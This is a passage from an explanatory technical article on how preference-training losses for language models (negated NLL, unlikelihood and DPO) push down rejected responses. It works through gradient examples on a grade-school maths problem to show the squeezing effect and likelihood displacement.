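# Penalising rejected responses in preference training of language models

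## What can be done with a rejected response

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using comparisons between responses. This normally follows pre-training on large amounts of text and supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a judgement of which is better. The better response is called chosen and the worse one rejected, and together with the prompt they make a preference pair. Developers can discard the rejected response and only train the model to imitate the chosen one, or they can also try to make the rejected one less likely.

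In one problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find how many she sold altogether. A chosen response would calculate 24 for May and answer 72, while a rejected response might double 48 instead of halving it, get 96 for May and answer 144. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built pairs of this kind in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* by sampling 30 solutions per problem from a model and checking the final answers against the answer key.

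Most preference data has no answer key, so people or a model compare the two responses. *DCRM* (2025), a study of what makes a good pair, describes some datasets in which both responses come from one model and others in which they come from two different models or people. Some datasets always mark the stronger model's response as chosen, without comparing the individual responses. A rejected response can therefore be quite good. Even the wrong solution to the clips problem is fluent English with one bad step, so penalising the whole response also penalises the good steps.

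### The probability of a response

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each by their sum, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, each one conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it:

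$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \cdots + \log p_\theta(y_{|y|} \mid x, y_{<|y|}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes.

The product of the token probabilities shrinks very fast as a response gets longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$, although no single token is unlikely. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, in this case −44.6, which a computer can handle without rounding it to zero. Halving any probability lowers its logarithm by 0.69. Longer responses add more negative terms to the sum, so some methods, such as *ORPO* (2024), divide it by the number of tokens.

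The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, just as the token probabilities do. If the answer 144 becomes less likely, at least one other response must become more likely.

### Four losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make smaller. Write $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one. Chosen-only training minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the chosen response and ignores the other:

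$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{chosen-only}} = -\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x).$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The formula omits the rejected response, but training can still change its probability. For example, the two solutions to the clips problem share most of their words, so training on one can make the other more or less likely.

To push the rejected response down, a trainer can add its log-probability to the loss with a positive coefficient $\alpha$:

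$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{negated}} = -\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \alpha \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x).$$

The added term is the negated NLL loss. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, used it against malicious and dull replies from a dialogue model. They derived it from the goal of reducing the rate at which the model produces bad replies, which means lowering the log-probability of the bad replies it samples. From preliminary experiments, they concluded that they also needed ordinary training on good data to keep the model's original performance.

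This term has no minimum. As $p$ approaches zero, $\log p$ falls towards minus infinity, so the loss keeps decreasing however unlikely the response already is. He and Glass set a limit outside the loss: their procedure stopped updating against a malicious reply once the reply no longer met their criterion for being too likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, point out that the term also contains no information about what the model should write instead.

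Unlikelihood loss does have a minimum. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced it to stop models from repeating themselves. For an unwanted token with probability $p$ the loss is $-\log(1-p)$, which reaches zero when $p$ does. In their basic version the unwanted tokens were those that had already occurred in the preceding text, and they added the penalty to the usual NLL loss on the correct next token. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended the penalty to entire unwanted replies, such as ones that contradict an earlier statement, by applying it to every token in turn. For a preference pair this gives

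$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlikelihood}} = -\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{|y^-|} \log\left(1 - p_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\right).$$

One practical reason to compute the penalty token by token is that the probability $p$ of a whole response is usually so small that $1 - p$ is indistinguishable from one. A penalty computed from $1 - p$ would then be zero before training began.

The two penalties differ most at the extremes, as their values for a single token show:

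| Probability of the unwanted token | Negated NLL, log p | Unlikelihood, −log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | −9.21 | 0.0001 |

Lowering a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the negated NLL loss by 4.6 but the unlikelihood loss by only 0.01. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces them by 0.6 and 1.6 respectively. The unlikelihood loss therefore falls mostly when likely tokens become less likely, and very little when rare tokens become rarer.

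Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate term for the rejected response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put both responses into one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant, set to 0.1 by default in their experiments. The reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually from before preference training. Each of the two logarithms measures how much a response's probability has risen or fallen relative to that copy. The margin $m$ is the difference between the two logarithms.

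The formula comes out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older and more laborious method. There, a trainer first fits a reward model $r(x,y)$ to the comparisons, then trains the language model to earn a high reward while a penalty of strength $\beta$ holds it near the reference model. The best possible solution to that problem is known:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

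where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues then assumed the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which a judge prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains is $\sigma(\beta m)$, and the DPO loss is minus the log of the probability of the judgement in the data. No separate reward model is needed.

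Training starts with the model equal to the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the margin later reaches 10 with $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31. The loss is the same whether the chosen response gained 5 in log-probability and the rejected one lost 5, the chosen lost 5 and the rejected lost 15, or the chosen gained 15 and the rejected gained 5. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) treats this as a basic defect of margin-based losses, which constrain the gap between the two log-probabilities but not their individual values.

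DPO also limits how hard it pushes down a rejected response. Wang and colleagues show that each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one with a single shared weight, which shrinks as the pair's margin grows. Unlikelihood loss pushes less as the unwanted token becomes rare, whereas DPO still pushes down a rejected response that is already very rare if the margin is small.

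The choice of reference model matters when comparing DPO with chosen-only training. Rafailov and colleagues used the fine-tuned model that had produced the pairs when it was available. When it was not, they first trained a model on the chosen responses and used it as both the reference and the starting point for DPO. In that case, chosen-only training is the first stage of DPO as well as the method it is compared with.

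### Two confusions of naming

The word "negative" in negative log-likelihood (NLL) refers to the minus sign in front of the logarithm, not to negative examples. Minimising the NLL of a response makes that response more likely, whether it is labelled chosen or rejected. An ordinary NLL loss on the answer 144 would therefore train the model to give that answer, and penalising it requires reversing the sign of the loss.

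Many recipes nevertheless advertise an "NLL term" next to DPO, and a reader could easily take it for the penalty. It is an extra dose of imitation. Pang and colleagues trained on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+NLL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|},$$

with the added term on the chosen response only. The developers of *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a model for grading the output of other models, adopted the same loss and gave the reason for leaving the rejected response out of the NLL term: they did not want to make poor responses more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains what the term adds. DPO makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the NLL term helps to keep it likely in absolute terms. The letter $\alpha$ is a trap here as well, since it weights the chosen response in this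 formula and the rejected response in the negated NLL and unlikelihood losses.

"Unlikelihood" has two meanings, and confusing them affects how one reads the evidence. Welleck and colleagues use it for the loss $-\log(1-p)$. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues cite Welleck's paper for a baseline called "Unlikelihood", but they describe it as maximising the log-probability of the chosen response while minimising that of the rejected one, with an optional coefficient between 0 and 1. The rejected response therefore gets the negated NLL loss. The baseline produced mostly meaningless text on summarisation and dialogue, which they attribute to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood. That explanation fits $\log p$, which has no lower limit, but not $-\log(1-p)$, so the failure should not count against the loss that Welleck and colleagues proposed. Later work has not settled on the DPO paper's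 usage. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), which compares supervised fine-tuning, unlikelihood and DPO for teaching models about negated prompts, applies its unlikelihood penalty to individual tokens.

### On-policy and off-policy responses

"Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained. An on-policy response is sampled from that model, while an off-policy response comes from another model, a person or an earlier version of the same model. The same response can therefore be on-policy for one model and off-policy for another. In *CroCo* (2026), responses written by aya-3B were on-policy data for training aya-3B and off-policy data for training EuroLLM-9B.

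Papers differ on which responses count as on-policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also includes responses from a recent checkpoint. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) is much looser and accepts any response to which the reference model gives more than some small probability, which would include a good deal of human writing. Pairs sampled from the reference model before DPO begins are on-policy at the first update but become less so with each later one. Wang and colleagues class DPO as an off-policy method because its pairs are fixed. Pang and colleagues drew new pairs from the latest model before each round of training. New pairs must be judged, which is cheap with an answer key and expensive with human judges.

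Penalising an on-policy rejected response lowers the probability of a mistake that the model actually makes. An off-policy rejected response may be a mistake that the model would almost never make. Penalising it then removes hardly any probability, but the update still changes the model's parameters and can affect other responses.

### What the evidence has to settle

If training makes 144 a less likely answer to the clips problem, the trainer hopes that 72 will become more likely. Neither of the separate penalties directs the probability there, and DPO guarantees only that 72 becomes more likely relative to 144. The probability could go to 96, another wrong answer, or to broken text. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), training models with DPO to refuse unsafe prompts shifted some probability from refusals to harmful responses. We can calculate how a single update changes the token scores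 from the softmax, but finding where the probability goes over thousands of updates requires measurements on real models.

The other question is whether penalising rejected responses produces a better model than training on the chosen responses alone. Chosen-only training needs no reference model, and its loss cannot fall below zero. A fair test of a penalty uses the same starting model, prompts and chosen responses for both methods and varies only the use of the rejected responses.

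## Calculation: how one penalty step redistributes probability

The softmax turns scores called logits into probabilities, so a loss can change the probabilities only by changing the logits. In a real network, all the logits depend on the same parameters, so an update aimed at one logit usually changes many others. The calculation is easiest if we ignore this at first and let every logit change independently, with a separate set of logits for each prefix (the prompt plus the tokens written so far). We can then work out an update by hand and see which effects come from the loss and the softmax alone.

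### The gradient of each loss

Write $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ for its probability. Gradient descent changes each logit by minus the step size $\eta$ times the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit. All the losses use the derivative of the log-probability of some token $y$:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_i} = \mathbb{1}[i=y] - p_i,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for the token $y$ itself and 0 for every other token. The $-p_i$ comes from the denominator of the softmax, since raising any logit increases the sum that divides all the exponentiated scores.

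An NLL step on $y$ therefore changes the logits by $\eta(\mathbb{1}[i=y] - p_i)$. It raises the logit of $y$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's own probability. The negated NLL loss reverses all the signs:

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,(p_i - \mathbb{1}[i=y]).$$

The unwanted token's logit falls by $\eta(1-p_y)$, and every other logit rises by $\eta p_i$. Likely tokens get a large increase and rare tokens get almost none.

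For the unlikelihood loss, the derivative of $-\log(1-p_y)$ with respect to $p_y$ is $1/(1-p_y)$, and the derivative of $p_y$ with respect to $z_i$ is $p_y(\mathbb{1}[i=y]-p_i)$. Multiplying them gives

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}\,(p_i - \mathbb{1}[i=y]).$$

This is the negated NLL step multiplied by $p_y/(1-p_y)$. The direction is the same and only the size differs.

Welleck and colleagues give the gradient for their full loss, NLL term included. With $x^*$ as a vector that has a 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere, the logits move in the direction

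$$x^* - m \odot p, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 - \alpha\,\dfrac{p_{\text{neg}}}{1-p_{\text{neg}}} & \text{if } i \neq i_{\text{neg}} \\[2mm] 1+\alpha & \text{if } i = i_{\text{neg}} \end{cases}$$

where $p_{\text{neg}}$ is the probability of the penalised token $i_{\text{neg}}$ and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Setting $\alpha$ to zero leaves the plain NLL step. With $\alpha = 1$, the logits of bystander tokens (neither correct nor penalised) fall as long as $p_{\text{neg}}$ is below 0.5 and rise once it is above.

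For DPO, the derivative of $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ with respect to the margin $m$ is $-\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, and *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derive the resulting change in the logits. At each position of the chosen response, the logits change by $\eta\beta\sigma(-\beta m)(\mathbb{1}[i=y^+_t]-p_i)$, and at each position of the rejected response, by the same expression with the sign reversed. A DPO update is therefore an NLL step on every chosen token plus a negated NLL step on every rejected token, both scaled by $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$.

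### How the push fades

The penalties on a single token all point the same way, so what separates them is the factor in front.

| Loss | Factor on the penalty | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Negated NLL | 1 | 1 at every probability |
| Unlikelihood | p/(1 − p) | 1 at p = 0.5; 0.11 at p = 0.1; 0.01 at p = 0.01 |
| DPO | σ(−βm), times the constant β | 0.5 at βm = 0; 0.12 at βm = 2; 0.02 at βm = 4 |

The negated NLL loss lowers a token's logit most when the token is already rare. The logit of a token with probability 0.9 falls by 0.1 times the step size, while that of a token with probability 0.05 falls by 0.95 times the step size. Unlikelihood multiplies this gradient by $p/(1-p)$, which turns $1-p$ into $p$, so it lowers the logits of likely tokens most, and the same two logits fall by 0.9 and 0.05 times the step size.

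DPO's weighting factor, $\sigma(-\beta m)$, falls slowly as the margin $m$ grows. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $\beta m$ reaches 2 only when the gap between the two log-probability ratios is 20. Beyond that point, the factor is close to $e^{-\beta m}$, so if the chosen response's probability stays fixed, the rejected response has to become ten billion times rarer before the push weakens tenfold. Under the unlikelihood loss, the push on a rare token weakens tenfold when the token becomes only ten times rarer. Rafailov and colleagues nonetheless credit DPO's weighting with preventing the degeneration they saw without it. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), another contrastive loss that Ren and Sutherland analyse in the same way, applies its push at a constant strength until the log-probability gap passes a set threshold, then stops.

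Training changes probabilities through logits, and a small change in a rare token's logit changes its probability by an amount proportional to the probability itself. This matters for two analyses of DPO, *Rethinking DPO* (2025) and *3D-Properties* (2024), which describe a push that grows as the rejected response becomes rarer. Both differentiate the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability and obtain a term with that probability in the denominator, so the term becomes very large as the probability approaches zero. The proportional change in probability cancels this denominator. *3D-Properties* also derives the token-level gradients and finds that those from the chosen and rejected responses are on the same scale. The trouble with penalising rare outputs must therefore have another cause.

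### One step on four outputs

Suppose that a model has written "The answer is" for the clips problem and can finish with one of four tokens. Token A is 96, with probability 0.60, and token B is 24, with probability 0.25. The chosen answer, C, is 72, with probability 0.10, and the rejected answer, D, is 144, with probability 0.05. The step size is 1, much larger than in real training, so that the changes are easy to see.

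A negated NLL step on D changes the four logits by +0.60, +0.25, +0.10 and −0.95. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit's change gives 1.093, 0.321, 0.111 and 0.019. Dividing these by their sum, 1.544, gives the second row of the table. The other rows use the same procedure, with equal weights where there are two terms.

| Step | A (96) | B (24) | C (72, chosen) | D (144, rejected) |
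|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Negated NLL on D | 0.708 | 0.208 | 0.072 | 0.013 |
| Unlikelihood on D | 0.607 | 0.248 | 0.098 | 0.047 |
| NLL on C | 0.403 | 0.238 | 0.301 | 0.058 |
| NLL on C, unlikelihood on D | 0.410 | 0.238 | 0.298 | 0.055 |
| NLL on C, negated NLL on D | 0.526 | 0.219 | 0.238 | 0.016 |

The negated NLL step lowers the probability of 144 (D), but it also lowers the probability of the correct answer, from 0.100 to 0.072. The lost probability goes to 96 (A), which is just as wrong. A gains 0.108 and D loses only 0.037, so about two thirds of A's gain comes from B and C, which do not appear in the loss.

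Repeating the step makes this much worse. After the second step, D's probability is below 0.003, yet the push on its logit is as strong as ever. After five steps, A is at 0.98 and the correct answer is at 0.004. Unlikelihood moves probability in the same direction, but only slightly for a token this rare. Five unlikelihood steps leave A at 0.63, C at 0.093 and D at 0.037.

In chosen-only training, the NLL step on C triples the correct answer's probability but also raises D from 0.050 to 0.058. The step lowers A's logit by 0.60 but D's by only 0.05, so D gets a larger share of the probability not assigned to C. The rise is temporary here, since a second NLL step takes C to 0.542 and D back to 0.049. Adding the unlikelihood loss on D at equal weight does not prevent the initial rise, because the loss lowers the logit of a token with probability 0.05 too little.

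### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland call the flow of probability towards the most likely output the "squeezing effect". They prove that a negated NLL step on a softmax classifier with fixed input features always lowers the probability of the penalised output and always raises that of the most likely other output. The changes in the remaining outputs' probabilities depend on the shape of the distribution.

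A short calculation shows how. For a small step, the relative change in an output's probability is the change in its own logit minus the average change over all logits, weighted by probability. With $S = \sum_j p_j^2$, an output $i$ other than the penalised output $y$ changes by

$$\frac{\Delta p_i}{p_i} \approx \eta\,(p_i + p_y - S).$$

Output $i$ gains probability only if $p_i$ is greater than $S - p_y$. In the example $S$ is 0.435, so the threshold is 0.385. A is above it, while B and C are below. The formula also implies that the rarest outputs lose the largest share of their probability. In the example, C lost 28 per cent and B 17 per cent.

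A larger $p_y$ lowers the threshold. If the trainer penalises A, the most likely output, the threshold is negative and every other output gains probability. A full step then gives probabilities of 0.454, 0.362, 0.125 and 0.059, as one would naively expect from a penalty. If the penalised output was already unlikely, the threshold is high and only the leading outputs gain. The rejected output has almost no probability to lose, but the step still raises each other output's logit by that output's probability, so the most likely output pulls ahead of the others.

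This matters for language models because their next-token distributions are often very uneven. The formula implies that when one token has a probability above about 0.62, penalising any other token lowers the probability of every token except the most likely one.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate these cases with a classifier that has 50 outputs, using a step size of 0.5. When all outputs start with a probability near 0.02, the probability taken from the penalised one spreads evenly over the rest. They also use an uneven distribution that favours outputs 5 to 11, with 11 the most likely. Penalising output 11 moves probability to 6, 9 and 10 and leaves the others almost unchanged. Penalising output 42, which starts at about 0.00001, greatly increases the probability of output 11 and lowers all the others, including the previously likely 6, 9 and 10. They compare penalising output 11 to on-policy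 DPO and penalising output 42 to off-policy DPO. The effect was stronger with 1,000 outputs, although they suspect that a larger effective step size may explain that.

Squeezing depends on the other logits rising by unequal amounts. If the update lowered only D's logit, by 0.95, the probabilities of A, B and C would all rise by the same 3 per cent and there would be no squeezing. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning, where they argue that squeezing limits the variety of solutions a model explores. In their appendix, however, they try to derive the effect from lowering one logit alone, and conclude that all other probabilities fall. This is a sign error, because lowering one term of the softmax's denominator raises every other probability. The error does not affect Ren and Sutherland's derivation, which uses the full gradient.

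Researchers disagree somewhat about what causes squeezing. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, attributes it to "improperly applied gradient ascent", meaning updates that increase a response's NLL. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, likewise blames an unregulated push on the rejected response rather than an inherent flaw in preference optimisation. It attributes the damage to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones, for which DPO's fading factor is often too weak. The factor does not help with rare responses at the start of training, because every margin is then zero and a rejected response that the model would never write gets the same factor of 0.5 as one it writes constantly.

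### When the two pushes cancel

So far the penalty has acted alone. In the last row of the table it acts together with an NLL step on the chosen output, and the squeezing disappears. Both outputs follow the same prefix, so both steps contain the same vector of probabilities $p$, once with a minus sign and once with a plus. With $e_C$ for a vector that has a 1 at C and 0 elsewhere, and $e_D$ likewise for D, the sum is

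$$\eta\,(e_C - p) + \eta\,(p - e_D) = \eta\,(e_C - e_D).$$

C's logit rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and those of A and B don't change. A and B still lose probability because C takes a larger share, but A remains 2.4 times as likely as B. DPO moves the logits in the same directions, but with $\beta$ at 0.1 its factor at the first update is 0.05, so a step of size 1 would raise C's probability only to 0.105 and lower D's only to 0.047. Trainers can make up for the smaller factor with a larger step size or more steps.

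With independent logits, a paired step of this kind always raises the probability of the chosen output, C, because C's logit is the only one that goes up. This guarantee requires equal weights on the two terms. If the penalty on D has a weight of 5 and the NLL on C has a weight of 1, the terms no longer cancel, and A rises to 0.859 while C drops to 0.053. DPO applies the same factor to both responses, so this imbalance cannot occur.

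The penalty also slows the rise of the chosen output, C, at first. C reaches 0.301 after one step of NLL alone but only 0.238 after the paired step, because NLL on C pushes A down and the penalty on D pushes it back up by the same amount. After two steps NLL alone is still ahead, at 0.542 against 0.463. After three the paired step is slightly ahead, at 0.702 against 0.694, because the NLL step shrinks as C becomes likely and the paired step, at fixed weights, does not. In this small example, the penalty separates 72 from 144 well but does little to make 72 more likely than 96.

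Real responses have many tokens, and the cancellation applies to only some of them. Suppose both solutions to the clips problem start with the same sentence about April, then the chosen one continues with "half" and the rejected one with "twice". Each token before this point is the same in both responses and follows the same prefix, so DPO pushes it up and down equally and the effects cancel completely. Where the responses diverge, the paired step raises "half" and lowers "twice".

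After that, the two responses no longer share a prefix. The model's probabilities after "half" are a different vector from its probabilities after "twice", so each later token of the rejected response receives a negated NLL step with no step on the chosen response to offset it. Each of these steps can squeeze probability towards whichever token was already most likely there. Ren and Sutherland analyse the penalty alone. They acknowledge that the pushes on the chosen and rejected responses cancel when the contexts are identical, argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts differ, and leave the cases in between to future work.

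If logits were independent, the squeezing after "twice" would not harm the chosen response, because it would only change what the model writes after it has already made the mistake. The chosen response would still gain at every token after the shared opening. In a network with shared parameters, however, updates for one context affect others, and the chosen response can lose probability. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* shows this for pairs that continue with the same words after the point where they differ.

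### Penalising whole responses or single tokens

When the unlikelihood loss is applied to a whole response with probability $P$, its gradient contains the factor $P/(1-P)$. For the earlier example of 200 tokens with probability 0.8 each, this factor is about $4 \times 10^{-20}$, so the loss would have almost no effect even with exact arithmetic.

One of two ways around this is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens before applying the penalty, which replaces $P$ with the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In the example, the mean is 0.8 and the factor is 4, or 0.02 for each of the 200 tokens. The penalty now has an effect, but its strength depends on the mean probability. If one crucial wrong token has a probability of 0.05 and the other 199 remain at 0.8, the mean only falls to 0.79.

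The other way is to penalise each token by its own probability, as Li and colleagues did with contradictory replies. This restores the push but distributes it badly when most of the response is correct. In the rejected solution to the clips problem, the mistake is the word "twice". If the model then writes "48 × 2 =", the next token, 96, is correct arithmetic. Suppose "twice" has probability 0.05 and 96 has probability 0.98. Token-level unlikelihood lowers the logit of "twice" by 0.05 times the step size and the logit of 96 by 0.98 times, so the harmless token gets nearly twenty times the push. Negated NLL lowers them by 0.95 and 0.02 times the step size, respectively. DPO and the length-normalised penalty divide their push between the two tokens in the same ratio as negated NLL, because each applies a single factor to the whole response.

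The same property of unlikelihood affects the words that both responses share. A token that appears in both openings receives the NLL loss from the chosen response and the unlikelihood loss from the rejected one, a total of $-\log p - \alpha\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 1/(1+\alpha)$. With equal weights ($\alpha = 1$), training pulls the token's probability towards 0.5, even if "Natalia" is the right way to begin and the model already gave it a probability of 0.95. With negated NLL at equal weight, the two terms would cancel.

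So neither penalty is safe on a response that is mostly good. Token-level unlikelihood weakens the confident and usually correct parts, whereas negated NLL goes after the rare tokens and risks squeezing. Knowing which tokens are bad would avoid most of the cost, and that was the situation for which Welleck and colleagues designed their loss. In one version they had the model continue passages from Wikipedia and penalised only tokens that belonged to repeated phrases. They also tried penalising tokens at random. Their measure of repetition was the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that duplicated another one, with the model always choosing its most likely next word:

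| Tokens penalised in the model's continuations | Repeated four-word sequences | Distinct words used |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 42.9% | 10,600 |
| Only those in repeated phrases | 13.0% | 12,700 |
| A random 10% | 25.3% | 9,900 |
| A random 90% | 43.4% | 5,300 |

Penalising a random 10 per cent of the tokens still helped, probably because the text was so repetitive that a random token was often a bad one. Penalising 90 per cent removed the benefit and halved the vocabulary. With beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step, the 90 per cent version did reduce repetition, from 49.5 to 23.1 per cent. Welleck and colleagues did not explain the discrepancy. Preference data usually doesn't mark which tokens in a rejected response are bad, so penalising the whole response is closer to the 90 per cent version than to the targeted one.

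## Theory: why the chosen response can lose probability too

If every logit could change independently, a step that pushes the chosen output up and the rejected output down with equal weight would always make the chosen one more likely. But in real models, the logits are linked. A network turns the prompt and the tokens written so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$, and each token $i$ in the vocabulary has a vector $W_i$ of the same length. The logit of token $i$ is the inner product $\langle W_i, h\rangle$, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. Changing $h$ therefore changes every logit at that position, and the logits of tokens with similar vectors tend to rise and fall together.

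The chosen response can therefore become less likely while the preference loss falls. Razin and colleagues call this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of a dataset's chosen responses over a training run that reduces the loss.

### A three-token example

Suppose a model can answer a question with No, Never or Yes, and a trainer prefers No to Never. For simplicity, let the hidden vector be a single number $h$ that starts at 0, and let the token vectors be −1 for No, −2 for Never and +1 for Yes. Fixed offsets added to the logits give starting probabilities of 0.6 for No, 0.3 for Never and 0.1 for Yes. Only $h$ changes in training.

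Raising $h$ by 1 lowers the logit of No by 1 and that of Never by 2, so the margin grows by 1. The gradient of the margin is therefore +1, and a step of size 1 takes $h$ from 0 to 1. This step also raises the logit of Yes by 1. Applying these changes to the starting probabilities, as in the earlier example with four outputs, gives the third row below.

| Training | h | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
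|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| One chosen-only step | 0.1 | 0.604 | 0.273 | 0.123 |
| One step on the margin | 1 | 0.414 | 0.076 | 0.510 |
| Three steps on the margin | 3 | 0.015 | 0.0004 | 0.985 |

At the start, "No" is twice as likely as "Never". After one step it is more than five times as likely, as the trainer wanted. But "No" has lost almost a third of its probability, and "Yes" is now the most likely answer. After three steps, the model almost always outputs "Yes".

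These steps are large. With very small steps, the probability of No first rises to a peak of 0.604 at $h = 0.135$, returns to 0.6 at about $h = 0.26$, and then keeps falling. Chosen-only training stops at the peak, where its gradient is zero. Training on the margin continues past the peak because increasing $h$ always widens the gap between No and Never. DPO moves in the same direction but multiplies each step by $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ it needs about twenty steps of size 1 to reach $h = 1$.

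### Which token vectors cause the fall

Razin and colleagues worked out the general condition for one pair of single-token responses, with both the hidden vector and the token vectors free to change. Write $p_+$ and $p_-$ for the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens and $W_+$ and $W_-$ for their vectors. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the chosen token's log-probability changes at the rate

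$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p_+ = c\Big[\,G - (1-p_+ + p_-)\,\langle W_+, W_-\rangle - \sum_{z \neq +,-} p_z\,\langle W_z,\, W_+ - W_-\rangle\Big],$$

$$G = (1-p_+)\|W_+\|^2 + p_-\|W_-\|^2 + (1-p_+ + p_-)\|h\|^2,$$

where $c$ is positive and, for DPO, equals $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$. The term $G$ is never negative, so it can only push the chosen token up. Their Theorem 1 concerns the other two terms. The chosen token does worse the more its vector resembles the rejected token's, and the more the likely bystander tokens point in the direction $W_+ - W_-$.

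The No and Never example keeps the token vectors fixed, so the $\|h\|^2$ part of $G$ drops out. At the start, the bracket is $1.6 - 1.4 - 0.1 = 0.1$, so the probability of No rises slightly. At $h = 1$ the bracket is $0.89 - 1.32 - 0.51 = -0.94$, so it falls. The last term has grown fivefold because Yes has become five times as likely. Once a bystander like Yes gains probability, it helps push the chosen token's probability down further.

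Under Theorem 2, the log-probability of a bystander token $z$ grows in proportion to $\langle W_z, W_+ - W_-\rangle$, plus an amount that is the same for every bystander, so the tokens with the largest inner product gain most. Subtracting $W_-$ from $W_+$ cancels whatever the two vectors have in common. No and Never both express refusal, and if Never is the stronger refusal, the difference points towards agreement. Token vectors in trained models often encode meaning as directions, and Razin and colleagues offer this as the reason that training a model to prefer No over Never sharply raised the probability of Yes in their experiments.

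Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token in a single-token pair can lose probability only if training changes the hidden vector. If only the token vectors change, the push on the chosen token outweighs the squeezing effect of the push on the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland had suggested squeezing as the cause of displacement, using a model in which only the token vectors change. Yuan and colleagues, in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, reach the same result as Razin and colleagues for a model that has a frozen hidden vector and spreads its probability evenly over some set of tokens. So squeezing may contribute to displacement in longer responses, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

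### Longer responses and the CHES score

For responses of many tokens, Razin and colleagues use a simplification called the unconstrained features model, which treats the hidden vector of every prefix as a separate parameter that training can change directly. In a real network, the same weights compute all the hidden vectors, so an update made after "twice" in the clips problem would also alter the hidden vector after "half". In the simplified model, prefixes can influence each other only through the token vectors, which all positions share.

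Under this assumption, Theorem 3 adds another quantity to the effects of the token vectors. With $h^+_k$ for the hidden vector that predicts token $k$ of the chosen response, and $h^-_{k'}$ likewise for the rejected one, the chosen response's log-probability falls faster the larger this is:

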